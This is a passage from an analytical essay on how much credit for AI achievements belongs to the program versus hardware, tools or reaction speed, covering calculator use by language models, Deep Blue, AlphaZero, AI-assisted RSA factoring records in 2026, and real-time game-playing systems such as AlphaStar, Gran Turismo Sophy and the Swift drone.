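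Word problems with large numbers were harder. When Google's Gemma 3 could choose whether to use the calculator, it did so on every plain multiplication and got essentially all of them right. On the word problems, it used the calculator 94 percent of the time but got only 56 percent right. Wu and colleagues limited every answer to 512 tokens, which may have cut off some of the reasoning. Even so, most of the remaining errors probably come from the steps before or after the calculation, because the calculator doesn't make arithmetic mistakes.

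*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compares nine models' answers in prose and in code. Code raised their accuracy only modestly, though it made long calculations more reliable and prevented slips such as a lost minus sign. Two models specialised in climate science couldn't write code well enough to benefit from running it. They got only 0.8 to 3.1 percent right in code, and did better in prose.

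### Who earns the credit?

Answering a question with a calculator takes three steps: recognising that the question calls for a calculation, setting the calculation up, and executing it. A pocket calculator does only the third step. The user has to do the first two, but a language model can do them instead.

Recognising a calculation can be difficult when there is no plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses its feature for adding 6 and 9 when it predicts the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model had to work out that the year depended on a sum, and which numbers to add, before it could add them.

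Models are less reliable at judging whether they need help. According to *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), models made the wrong choice about using a calculator on 26.5 to 54.0 percent of arithmetic questions, either calling it for questions they could answer without it or failing to call it for ones they couldn't. An unnecessary call usually only wastes time, but a missed one can produce a wrong answer.

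Planning a calculation is also separate from carrying it out. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) sorts a model's errors on Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Calculation errors were common with both three and four numbers, but planning errors became much more common with four. A calculator would remove the calculation errors but not the planning errors. The middle group in Prony's workshop did this kind of planning.

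Burnell and colleagues give several reasons for testing the whole system instead of isolating the model. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, and the components may be hard to separate. A score for the model alone would also be weak evidence of how the system performs when people use it with its tools. Finally, the human brain has specialised parts too, and intelligence tests assess them together.

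These are good reasons for judging a product, but weaker ones for deciding what deserves credit for arithmetic. Researchers can easily separate a calculator from a model, at least when they control the tools. Wu and colleagues tested each model without a calculator, with a compulsory one and with an optional one, and the differences between the scores showed what the calculator contributed. Burnell and colleagues themselves point out that a test of historical memory becomes a test of searching if the system can look up the answers online. Similarly, a multiplication test with a calculator mainly measures whether the model can copy two numbers into an expression and copy the result out.

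Their rule that people should have the same tools as the system seems the fairest basis for comparing a person with a system that calls a calculator. If both have a calculator, any difference in accuracy comes from recognising and setting up the problem. If the model gets the product right without a tool, however, it should get credit for the execution even on the program-only view, because its trained weights produced the answer. This is a real ability, although a calculator could do the same job with a tiny fraction of the computation.

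Even with a tool, a system does a single calculation more slowly than the chip can, because the model has to write the request first. If the request takes 20 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model uses about 2.8 trillion operations to request one multiplication. But the computation needed to write a request hardly depends on how much work is requested. The model uses about 14 trillion operations to write a 100-token program that adds up a billion numbers, and the chip can then do the additions in about a second. A system gets the chip's speed when the model can describe a large job in a short program, and a person who writes the same program gets it too.

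## How much of a superhuman result is due to the hardware?

Part of what people call computer speed comes from the program. The textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, by Thomas Cormen and colleagues, illustrates this with two ways of sorting a list of numbers. Insertion sort works the way most people arrange a hand of cards, taking each number in turn and sliding it past the larger ones until it fits. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and combines the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers.

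In the textbook's hypothetical example, sorting *n* numbers takes 2*n*² steps with insertion sort and 50*n* log₂ *n* steps with merge sort, where log₂ *n* is roughly the number of halvings needed to reduce *n* to 1. The 2 reflects a carefully written insertion sort, and the 50 reflects a wasteful merge sort. In the table, the slow machine does 10 million steps a second and the fast one 10 billion.

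| Program and machine | Time to sort 10 million numbers | Longest list sorted in one second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insertion sort, slow machine | 20 million seconds (231 days) | 2,200 |
| Insertion sort, fast machine | 20,000 seconds (5.6 hours) | 71,000 |
| Merge sort, slow machine | 1,163 seconds (19 minutes) | 14,500 |
| Merge sort, fast machine | 1.2 seconds | 8.7 million |

Merge sort is about 17,000 times as fast as insertion sort for 10 million numbers on either machine, and the fast machine runs either program 1,000 times as fast as the slow one. The choice of algorithm therefore contributes more to the 1.2-second result than the hardware does.

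### Why the shares are not unique

If improvement is measured in seconds saved, the program's share depends on which change comes first. Suppose an owner starts with insertion sort on the slow machine. If she switches to merge sort first, she saves more than 99.99 percent of the original time, and a new machine can then save almost nothing. If she buys the machine first, it saves 99.9 percent, and merge sort saves nearly all of the remaining 0.1 percent. Measuring improvement as a factor avoids the problem for this list, because the program makes sorting 17,000 times faster and the machine makes it 1,000 times faster in either order.

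But the factor of 17,000 holds only for a list of 10 million numbers. Insertion sort needs fewer steps than merge sort for lists shorter than about 190 numbers. Merge sort's advantage grows with the length of the list, and a faster machine lets people sort longer lists, so faster hardware and better algorithms make each other more valuable.

The last column of the table shows that switching to merge sort lengthens the list that can be sorted in one second about 6.5-fold on the slow machine and 123-fold on the fast one. Changing both the program and the machine lengthens it almost 3,900-fold. If every tenfold gain counts as one unit, the program accounts for 23 percent of the total when it is changed first and 58 percent when it is changed second. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, averages the two orders and gives the program about 40 percent. That is a reasonable convention for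 dividing credit, but it doesn't measure anything about the program alone, because part of the gain exists only when the good program runs on the fast machine.

### Deep Blue's 36 billion positions

People have argued about how much credit the hardware deserves most often over chess. A chess program looks ahead to positions that might arise and scores each one for how likely it is to lead to a win. Each extra turn it looks ahead multiplies the number of positions, so the computation needed grows quickly. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, give the example of a game with ten possible moves a turn, where four turns lead to 10,000 positions and six turns to a million. The number grows even faster in chess, where a typical position has about 35 legal moves.

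Deep Blue could examine up to 200 million positions a second when it beat Kasparov in 1997. Halfhill (1997), in *Searching for Deep Blue*, an article for the computer magazine BYTE, calculated that it could examine 36 billion in the three minutes or so that a tournament player has for each move. IBM estimated that Kasparov considered about three a second, so he would have needed 380 years to consider as many. Halfhill called brute force the overwhelming factor, arguing that IBM's programmers and chess advisers could almost certainly have beaten Kasparov themselves with 380 years for each move, and that the machine simply gave them that time.

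But with 35 moves a turn, a program that examined every line of play would get only about seven turns ahead after 36 billion positions. Deep Blue avoided most of that work with a method called alpha–beta pruning. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level. It then tries another move and finds that one of the replies wins the program's queen. It can drop this move without examining the other replies, because a good opponent would choose the one that wins the queen.

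Pruning leads to the same choice of move as the full search. If the program tries good moves first, it can look about 13 turns ahead instead of seven by examining the same 36 billion positions. Without pruning, Deep Blue would have needed around 19,000 years per move to look that far. According to Halfhill, it typically looked 30 turns ahead, which is possible only along a few lines that the program had selected. "Brute force" is therefore only partly accurate, because Deep Blue examined an enormous number of positions but skipped far more.

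Some of Deep Blue's speed also came from knowledge of chess. It did most of its work on special chips that could only play chess. Halfhill counts 512 of these chips, while Thompson and colleagues count 480. Each could evaluate 2 to 3 million moves a second, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for Chessmaster 5000, a leading commercial program. Yet a chess chip had only 1.3 million transistors, while the Pentium II, a desktop processor of the time, had 7.5 million. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, had built the rules for generating and judging moves into the circuits. A comparison that credits all of the speed to the hardware therefore leaves out the chess program inside it.

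Halfhill thought the decisive change between Deep Blue's loss to Kasparov in 1996 and its win in 1997 was that IBM had doubled the machine's speed. The Deep Blue team's rule of thumb makes this doubtful. It used *Elo ratings*, the standard measure of chess strength, in which a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76 percent. The team expected a tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 points, so doubling the speed should add only about 60.

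Kasparov won the first match 4–2 and lost the second 3½–2½, a swing equivalent to about 180 rating points. At face value, doubling the speed explains a third of that swing. But six games are far too few to measure a rating, and Halfhill mentions that Kasparov was reportedly not at his best. IBM had also hired grandmasters, enlarged the machine's database of past games, and made the program's method of judging positions adjustable between games. Because the company changed the program and the machine together, the two matches can't show which change was responsible for IBM's win.

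### Blind steps and racing fruit flies

Many commentators said Deep Blue showed no intelligence, because it searched millions of sequences "blindly" without understanding the position. The AI researcher Drew McDermott replied in *The New York Times* within days of the match. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997), the original version of the article, he agreed that Deep Blue was not intelligent, but only because it was so narrow. It could win a game but could not recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had won.

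McDermott thought it was a mistake to deny that Deep Blue is intelligent because its steps are blind. Any real explanation of intelligence must refer to smaller pieces of behaviour that are not intelligent themselves. A brain presumably works because billions of neurons carry out simple operations, none of which shows any intelligence. So if a truly intelligent computer ever exists, its steps will also look as blind as Deep Blue's.

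McDermott gave an example from chess. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the current position with 10,000 positions she has studied. The right one "just occurs" to her, so people call her insightful. If a computer did the same thing, it would leave a record of 10,000 laborious comparisons, and people would call it mechanical. Kasparov's sense of how many moves he considered is also weak evidence, because people are unaware of nearly everything their brains do. McDermott concluded that Deep Blue was "a little bit" intelligent.

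His argument works against anyone who infers a lack of intelligence from unintelligent steps. But it applies equally to a program that needs 36 billion steps for a move and to one that needs 500. The number of steps bothered John McCarthy, one of the researchers who coined the term "artificial intelligence". In *AI as Sport*, a 1997 review in Science, he compared computer chess to genetics. Geneticists learned a great deal from fruit flies by using them to study heredity. If they had spent the century breeding the flies for racing, he wrote, they would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies.

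McCarthy took the huge amount of computing that champion-level play required as a sign of how little researchers understood about intelligence. He proposed a fixed-hardware comparison in the form of tournaments that would severely limit each program's computing, so that better ideas would win instead of bigger machines. His view is compatible with McDermott's, because a chess program may be slightly intelligent however it finds its moves and still have taught researchers little about how to find them with less computing. Morris and colleagues, who grade systems by results, place Deep Blue near the top of their scale for narrow systems.

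### What faster machines add

Faster hardware doesn't necessarily make a chess program play better. Turing wrote a chess program around 1950, before he had a computer that could run it, and carried out the instructions by hand. According to Thompson and colleagues, this took 15 to 30 minutes a move, and a computer of 2017 could do it in under five milliseconds. The same program would run at least 180,000 times faster but choose the same moves, because it searches only two moves ahead however much time is left.

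Most later programs use extra time to look further ahead, so speed helps them a lot. In the early 1980s, the builders of the chess machine Belle ran matches between versions of it that differed only in search depth. Each extra turn of depth added roughly 200 rating points, though the gain shrank as depth increased. Belle examined 100,000 positions a second, which let it search about eight turns ahead, and it often beat masters without any theoretical breakthrough. Dan and Kathleen Spracklen, who wrote the program Sargon, estimated that 90 percent of the progress in this period came from evaluating positions faster and only 10 percent from evaluating them better. Not all of that 90 percent is due to hardware, because tighter code also speeds up evaluation.

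Thompson and colleagues compiled a longer record, from a 1957 program to the 2019 computer chess championship. Over that time, the computing power programs used grew about 100 million-fold. Each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 242 rating points, close to the Deep Blue team's estimate. A program with that gain would score about 80 percent against its earlier version. Computing power accounted for 88 percent of the variation in strength, which left 12 percent for everything else, including better algorithms.

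Each 242-point gain in rating requires ten times as much computing power as the one before, so the fifth requires 10,000 times as much as the first. Thompson and colleagues found the same pattern in Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Performance in these fields rose steadily only because computing power grew exponentially.

The 88 percent doesn't show that programmers contributed only 12 percent, though. Programs and machines improved during the same decades, and when two causes rise together, a statistical fit can attribute some of one's effect to the other. Thompson and colleagues also measured computing power by the number of positions a program examined, which increases when the code is more efficient.

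Experiments that hold the machine fixed show a much larger contribution from the program. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program would have reached Kasparov's level on a single 100-megahertz 486, an ordinary desktop processor from 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat him on vastly more powerful hardware. They also cite evidence that old programs play much better on modern machines. As in the sorting example, both the program and the machine made a large difference.

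A more direct test came in 2009, when the program Pocket Fritz 4, running on an HTC phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's maximum. By Thompson and colleagues' figure, a speed difference that large should lower a program's rating by nearly 1,000 points. Yet the phone's results in the tournament corresponded to a rating of 2898, compared with 2880 for Deep Blue. Ten games against opponents weaker than Kasparov can't establish that the phone was stronger, but they make a gap of 1,000 points very hard to believe. Better programming in the twelve years since Deep Blue played Kasparov had made up for most of the missing speed.

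In 2021 the leading chess program, Stockfish, had a rating of 3547, which is 665 points above the highest rating any human player has reached. The size of the gap is uncertain because programs earn their ratings mostly by playing other programs, but Stockfish would certainly beat the best human players in a match. It can do so on an ordinary computer, so its superiority doesn't depend on exceptional hardware.

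### Chess with less search, or none

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, relied much less on search. According to DeepMind's 2018 account, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 of their 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Its trained network identified which moves were worth following up, so AlphaZero could ignore most of the positions that Stockfish checked.

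A system that searches fewer positions can still use more hardware. AlphaZero searched about a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish but used more than a thousandth of the computing, because running a large network on one position takes many more operations than Stockfish's simpler scoring did. AlphaZero played on four of Google's specialised AI chips, and DeepMind had used 5,000 such chips to generate the practice games. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind system that combined networks with a selective search, used roughly 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

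Anian Ruoss and colleagues removed the search altogether in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They trained a transformer with up to 270 million parameters to estimate how good each legal move is. It plays the move with the best estimate, without working through the possible replies. On the chess site Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 against humans in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes. They call this grandmaster level. Lichess ratings use a different scale from official ratings, so 2895 doesn't mean that the model would have matched Kasparov.

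This is strong evidence that good chess doesn't require brute force during play. A faster chip would give the same move sooner, just as it would give the same wrong answer sooner from a language model that gets a product wrong. But the model learned from Stockfish, which had scored 15 billion moves in 530 million positions. Ruoss and colleagues put this work at 8,864 days on a single machine, or about 24 years. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes their approach as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer. Stockfish did the search before the game began, and the model's weights contain the results.

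How much the hardware contributes therefore depends on whether one counts only the game or the whole project. It contributes very little during the game, because the model does a modest, fixed amount of computation for each move, but more over the whole project, since nobody could have scored 15 billion moves by hand. The design of the network also matters. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* presents a network that takes better account of where the pieces stand in relation to one another, and it matches earlier grandmaster-level transformers with a thirtieth of the computation. It can also recognise a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break down. Conventional engines struggle with fortresses because looking further ahead reveals nothing new.

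### The RSA records of 2026

Chess programs play on their own, but in two record calculations of September 2026, an AI agent, meaning a model that can carry out long tasks with software tools, prepared the work for a conventional program. The task was to find the two prime numbers whose product is a given large number. RSA, a widely used encryption method, is secure because this is difficult. In 1991 the company behind RSA published a list of such numbers as a challenge, and the record had stood at 250 digits since 2020.

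On 3 September, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number, with help from the company's Devin agents. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 270-digit RSA-896, named for its length in binary digits. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) gives both prime factors and says he found them "with Claude".

Both records used the *general number field sieve*, an algorithm that mathematicians developed decades ago. A fast machine could not have factored numbers this large by trying one prime after another. The prime factors of RSA-260 have 130 digits each, and there are more than 10¹²⁷ smaller primes to try. A billion chips that each tested a billion primes a second would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ years.

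A small number such as 91 shows the idea behind the sieve. Because 91 is the difference between two squares, 100 and 9, it equals (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), or 7 × 13. Nobody can guess suitable squares for a large number, so the sieve first collects billions of *relations*, which are equations between numbers that break down into small primes. A second stage then finds a combination of them that produces a square on each side.

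kjfriedo, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a Slovak-language report, summarises how Lu did it. He used no new algorithm. He started from CADO-NFS, an open-source version of the sieve, and moved the heavy parts to graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once. The Devin agents helped to write and speed up the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the runs. Collecting 13.85 billion relations took 3,813 GPU-days, out of about 4,900 in total. At market prices the computing would have cost around $414,000, though Lu used spare capacity. He estimated that collecting relations cost about a tenth as much as with the best method publicly known before.

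The second record was achieved in a similar way. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted CADO-NFS to GPUs, and that the job ran for ten days and used about 30 GPU-years. *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Weis's account, adds that Claude also managed the calculation, which ran on up to 2,048 GPUs that weren't needed for more urgent work. Weis said that the work did not meaningfully speed up the number field sieve itself.

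One way to divide the credit is to remove each contributor and see what is left:

- **The algorithm.** Without it or something similar, nobody factors either number on any machine.
- **The chips.** Without GPUs, the job is still possible but slow. Hall, in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, reports that the record of 2020 took thousands of computers several months. Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on that record, expected RSA-260 to need about three times as much computing.
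- **The agent.** Without it, skilled programmers would have to write and tune the GPU code themselves. That would probably take them much longer, but the calculation would then run just as fast.

These losses can't be added up to show how much the GPUs and the adapted software each contributed, because the tenfold saving required both and neither was useful for this job alone. To isolate the agent's contribution, somebody would have to compare its code with code written by a human expert for the same chips in the same time. Neither Lu nor Weis reported such a test.

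The result doesn't show how much the agent did, because the primes would be the same whoever found them. The day after the first record, before Lu had explained his method, Hall wrote that Lu seemed not to have used AI at all. It is also unclear whether the records are superhuman in any interesting sense. No person could factor these numbers by hand, but that was already true of the 2020 record, which people set with ordinary software. The new records may partly reflect the fact that nobody had recently spent $414,000 on computing for the problem. The agent's work was not trivial, however.

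 Porting a large mathematical program to a different kind of chip is difficult work, and doing it well made the calculation affordable.

AI's contribution is clearer in later work on RSA. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents, working with cryptographers, found one way to lower the cost of forging signatures and another to lower the cost of factoring keys. If a new method needs less work on the same chips, the saving can't come from the hardware. Neither this work nor the September records put RSA-2048, the common modern standard, within reach. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, describes it as still out of range for conventional computers.

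### Better methods or more chips?

The same question arises for AI progress as a whole, because companies have been improving their methods and buying more chips at the same time. Researchers try to separate the two by estimating how much less computing a newer method needs to reach the same score. Genewein and colleagues put the reduction at threefold each year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Anson Ho and colleagues placed many tests on a common scale and estimated about sixfold. Over three years, the computing required would fall 27-fold at the lower rate and 216-fold at the higher one.

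*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, gives a reason to distrust any single figure. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models and measured how much efficiency was lost. These innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others described in the literature brought the total to under a hundredfold.

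Most of the missing gain appeared only at large scale. The biggest part came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network, with transformers, whose advantage grows with the amount of computing, much as merge sort's grows with the size of the job. Once Gundlach and colleagues allowed for this effect of scale, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain. Algorithmic progress over those years was therefore much slower for someone with a small computer than for a company with a data centre.

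Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the number. Kaplan has access to training records that outside researchers lack, so his statement is good evidence that better methods, and not just larger training runs, produced much of the recent improvement.

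He still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because researchers need chips to find out which methods work. A company may run many experiments to find a better training method, then train its next model with no more computing than the last. In a fixed-hardware comparison of the two models, the whole improvement would count as an improvement in the program, although the company could not have found that program without the chips.

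## What has a machine shown when it wins by reacting faster?

A chess program uses extra speed to examine more positions before it moves. In a real-time contest, speed can also help a machine act sooner on the same decision its opponent would make. Electronics can respond to a signal within a few milliseconds, while people usually need 200 to 250. A machine that wins such a contest may have made better decisions, or it may only have reacted faster.

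To test whether a machine depends on speed to win, researchers can delay what it sees or cap the number of actions it can take, then check whether it still wins.

### Watson's thumb

In a match broadcast in February 2011, IBM's question-answering system Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the best players in the history of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. After the host reads a clue, an operator switches on a light to signal that players may press their buzzers. The first player to press gets to answer, gaining the clue's value if right and losing it if wrong. A player who presses before the light comes on is locked out for about a quarter of a second.

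IBM took some steps to make the contest fair. *How Watson “sees,” “hears,” and “speaks” to play Jeopardy!* (Gondek, 2010) explains that Watson received each clue as text when it appeared on the board and pressed an ordinary buzzer with a mechanical thumb. It also had to wait for an electronic signal sent when a light told the human players they could buzz. The best human players time their press for the end of the host's last word instead of waiting for the light, so they could sometimes beat Watson's fastest possible reaction.

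Human players on *Jeopardy!* have to guess when the buzzers will become active, but IBM's Watson did not. *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'* (Markoff, 2011) reports that Watson could press within 10 ms when it was highly confident of its answer, and that it was first on 24 of the 30 clues in one round. IBM's researchers acknowledged that the "buzzer factor" had helped, though Watson's opponents, Jennings and Rutter, said it was not necessarily unfair. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2013) estimated that Watson would win the buzzer about 70 percent of the time when two players of their class were also trying to answer, compared with 33 percent if all three were equally quick.

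A light sensor wired to the thumb would also have won most of those races, but it would have lost money on every one because it had no information about the clues. Watson's fast thumb was valuable only because Watson usually had the right answer by the time the host stopped reading. But Watson's opponents usually knew the answer too, so on many clues buzzer speed decided who got the money. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that the ten best human players tried to answer about 86 percent of clues and got about 92 percent of those right.

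Watson played the televised match with no delay added to its buzzer, so the result can't show how it would have done with human reflexes. The evidence is better for its other decisions, such as how much to bet and which clue to choose. In simulated games, Tesauro and colleagues found that Watson won 50 percent of the time with simple rules for these decisions and 70 percent with their best methods. These methods did not make Watson buzz faster, so the extra wins came from better choices.

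### AlphaStar's bursts

In the video game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Professionals give hundreds of commands a minute. In December 2018, DeepMind's system AlphaStar won all five games against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz.

DeepMind reported in *AlphaStar* (2019) that the system averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, its human opponents, and took an average of 350 ms to react. DeepMind attributed the wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking or reactions. Five days later, it clarified that TLO's figure was high because he used keys that repeat a command rapidly, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

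Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, looked at what the players were doing when they acted fastest. In the second game between MaNa and AlphaStar, MaNa averaged 615 actions a minute over his fastest five seconds, and AlphaStar averaged 495 over its fastest five. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and a building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, when most of its actions moved units or chose targets.

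In the five games against MaNa, Korzekwa found six occasions when AlphaStar averaged over 500 actions a minute in combat for more than five seconds. In 15 games between human professionals, combat peaks were mostly between 200 and 350, and he could not confirm any above 450. AlphaStar also didn't use a mouse, so it never misclicked, and it could see all the visible parts of the map without moving the camera. He concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, although he thought this was harder to show than many of DeepMind's critics believed.

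In a live rematch in January 2019, MaNa beat a new version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera around the map as people do. The result did little to settle the question, because this version had received only half as much training and MaNa won by exploiting an obvious flaw in how it managed its army.

DeepMind then tightened the limits in consultation with professional players and the game's publisher. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a version that viewed the game through an in-game camera and could take at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. It acted about 110 ms after each observation. It also chose in advance when to look at the game again, on average 370 ms later, so it could be slow to respond to a surprise. Playing anonymously online, it ranked above 99.8 percent of human players.

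AlphaStar's rank under these limits is good evidence that it made strong decisions, since most of the players it outranked could act as fast as it could. But it was not superhuman. Its best rating was 6,275 and TLO's was about 6,335, so they were almost evenly matched. The earlier version had beaten him 5–0. The limits may not explain the whole difference, because TLO played those games with an army he doesn't use professionally, and the later version was also trained differently.

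Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents under different caps on how often they could act. A much lower cap made the agents weaker, as expected, but so did a higher one. The researchers suggest that the faster agents spent their training perfecting small manoeuvres in battle instead of learning a variety of strategies. If so, a speed limit during training removes an unfair advantage and also changes what the program learns.

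Some players reject the attempt to separate speed from skill. In an online discussion of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, a former semi-professional called the debate about action rates misguided. In this player's view, being good at StarCraft means working out the right actions very fast, and a weak player needs seconds to find a move that a professional sees at once. This is a fair point about deciding quickly, which depends on the program as well as the chip, but it is less convincing about clicking. A professional in mid-battle may know which ten units to move and be unable to get the mouse to all of them in time. We can't tell from a count of actions per minute whether a player is slow to decide or slow with the mouse.

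### Delay and anticipation

OpenAI Five, a system that played the team battle game Dota 2, had reactions much closer to a person's. The game advances 30 steps a second, so a program could in theory act every 33 ms. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the system looked at only every fourth step and based each action on the previous observation rather than the latest one. New information therefore took 167 to 267 ms to affect its play. People take about 250 ms to react in laboratory tests, and probably longer during a match. OpenAI wanted reactions closer to the human scale, and the delay also reduced the computing needed because the game and the model could run at the same time instead of waiting for each other.

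According to Vinyals and colleagues, OpenAI Five beat a professional team and 99.4 percent of its online opponents. Quick reflexes are unlikely to explain that record, since its reaction times overlapped with the human range. But similar reaction times don't make a contest equal in other ways. The matches used simplified rules and a limited set of characters, hand-written code made some of the system's decisions, and the system did not have to view the game through a camera.

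Delays did far more damage to programs that played the fighting game Super Smash Bros. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes agents that reacted in two frames, or 33 ms, compared with over 200 ms for people. Agents retrained with longer delays were still fairly strong at two or four frames, but their performance dropped sharply at around six to ten frames (100 to 167 ms), when their reactions were still faster than a human's.

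*At Human Speed* (2018) suggests that these agents did worse with a delay because they did not compensate for it, rather than because they had little except their reflexes. It also found that performance fell drastically as the delay grew. But agents redesigned to make predictions that compensated for their out-of-date view of the game could challenge world-class players while reacting at human-like speeds.

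The original agents did not need to anticipate attacks, because they could see one begin and respond almost at once. People have to learn anticipation to play well, just as *Jeopardy!* champions learn to predict when the light will come on. So when a delay makes a program lose, it shows that the program relied on fast reactions, but a better program may still win despite the delay.

### A racing driver with slower reflexes

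Sony's Gran Turismo Sophy is the clearest case of a machine that still won when its reactions were delayed. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how it learned to drive in a realistic racing game. It reacted in 23 to 30 ms, compared with the 200 to 250 ms often quoted for professional athletes. In July 2021, three leading players tried to beat its lap times, each on a different track, and none succeeded. Valerio Gallo came closest, lapping Lago Maggiore in 114.466 seconds against Sophy's 114.249.

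Wurman and colleagues retrained Sophy for the Lago Maggiore track with delays of 100, 200 and 250 ms, and it achieved a superhuman lap time with each of them. The track was a demanding test because human drivers came closer to Sophy there than on the other two tracks, so even a small loss of pace would have put it behind them.

The drivers' accounts also suggest that Sophy made better choices. Emily Jones noticed that she braked later than Sophy into the first turn, but that Sophy came out faster and beat her to the next corner. Gallo later improved his best lap to 114.181 seconds, slightly quicker than the Sophy lap that had beaten him. Extra practice may have helped, but he presumably also learned from seeing Sophy's path around the track, which a person can copy, unlike a 30 ms reaction time.

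Sophy had no advantage in how often it could act, either. It adjusted its controls 10 times a second, while a human player's wheel and pedals register changes 60 times a second. The researchers tried rates from 5 to 60 times a second and found no substantial benefit above 10.

However, the delayed versions only drove alone. On an empty track nothing unexpected happens, so a driver who knows where the bend is can start braking in time despite slow reactions. An opponent who brakes early or swerves is harder to predict. In the first team race, in July 2021, four copies of Sophy lost 86–70 to four top Japanese players. Sophy won the rematch 104–52 in October, after the researchers improved the training, enlarged the network and gave it a better mix of opponents to practise against.

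Sophy reacted much faster than its opponents in both races but didn't win the first, so its faster reactions can't explain why it did better in the second. They may still have helped it win in October, and so may its exact information about the load on each tyre and the position of cars behind it. Finding out would require racing a version of Sophy with delayed reactions against people.

### A drone's head start

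Swift, an autonomous racing drone, raced against human champions using real aircraft. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports that Swift took 40 ms to turn sensor input into a command, compared with an average of 220 ms for expert pilots. Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human time, which Vanover set.

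After the starting tone, Swift took off on average 120 ms before the human pilots, which is about a quarter of its half-second lead. It also gained time by accelerating harder and taking tighter turns. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that it plans further ahead than human pilots, who seem to think only as far as the next gate. In one difficult manoeuvre, the human pilots were faster at the beginning and the end but slower overall.

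This makes it likely that Swift also flew better, but the researchers didn't add a delay to test that. The head start is only the easily measured part of the advantage of reacting faster. A drone that notices a drift within 40 ms can correct it while it is still small, so it may be able to take turns that would be too risky for a slower pilot. Swift's camera put it at a disadvantage, taking 30 pictures a second while the human pilots' cameras took 120, but Swift could also sense its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground can't feel.

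Swift lost ten races, eight because it collided with a gate or the other drone and two because it was slower. It flew as fast as it could whether it was ahead or behind, while a human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash. Swift's quick reactions did not make up for that weakness in its strategy.

### When reacting is the job

These tests remove the advantage of fast reactions before judging a player's skill. That makes sense for StarCraft, which was designed for human hands, but much less sense for driving on a public road. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 7 metres in 250 ms and less than 1 metre in 30 ms. If a child runs into the road, that 6-metre difference may decide whether the car stops in time. Suppose a self-driving car brakes sooner than any person could, and adding a 250 ms delay would remove its whole advantage. That result would be evidence that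 the car chooses no better than a human driver, but its passengers would still be safer without the delay.

The program deserves part of the credit for the faster braking. A simple electronic switch can react within milliseconds, but it can't tell a child from a shadow. The hard part is recognising the child correctly in so little time, which depends on the program. A larger network may recognise more but take longer to run on the same chip. Sophy's reaction time, for example, varied with the size of its network. On the program-only view, then, AI can get some credit for low latency if its designers found a way to make a good decision with less computation.

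### Three days for a proof

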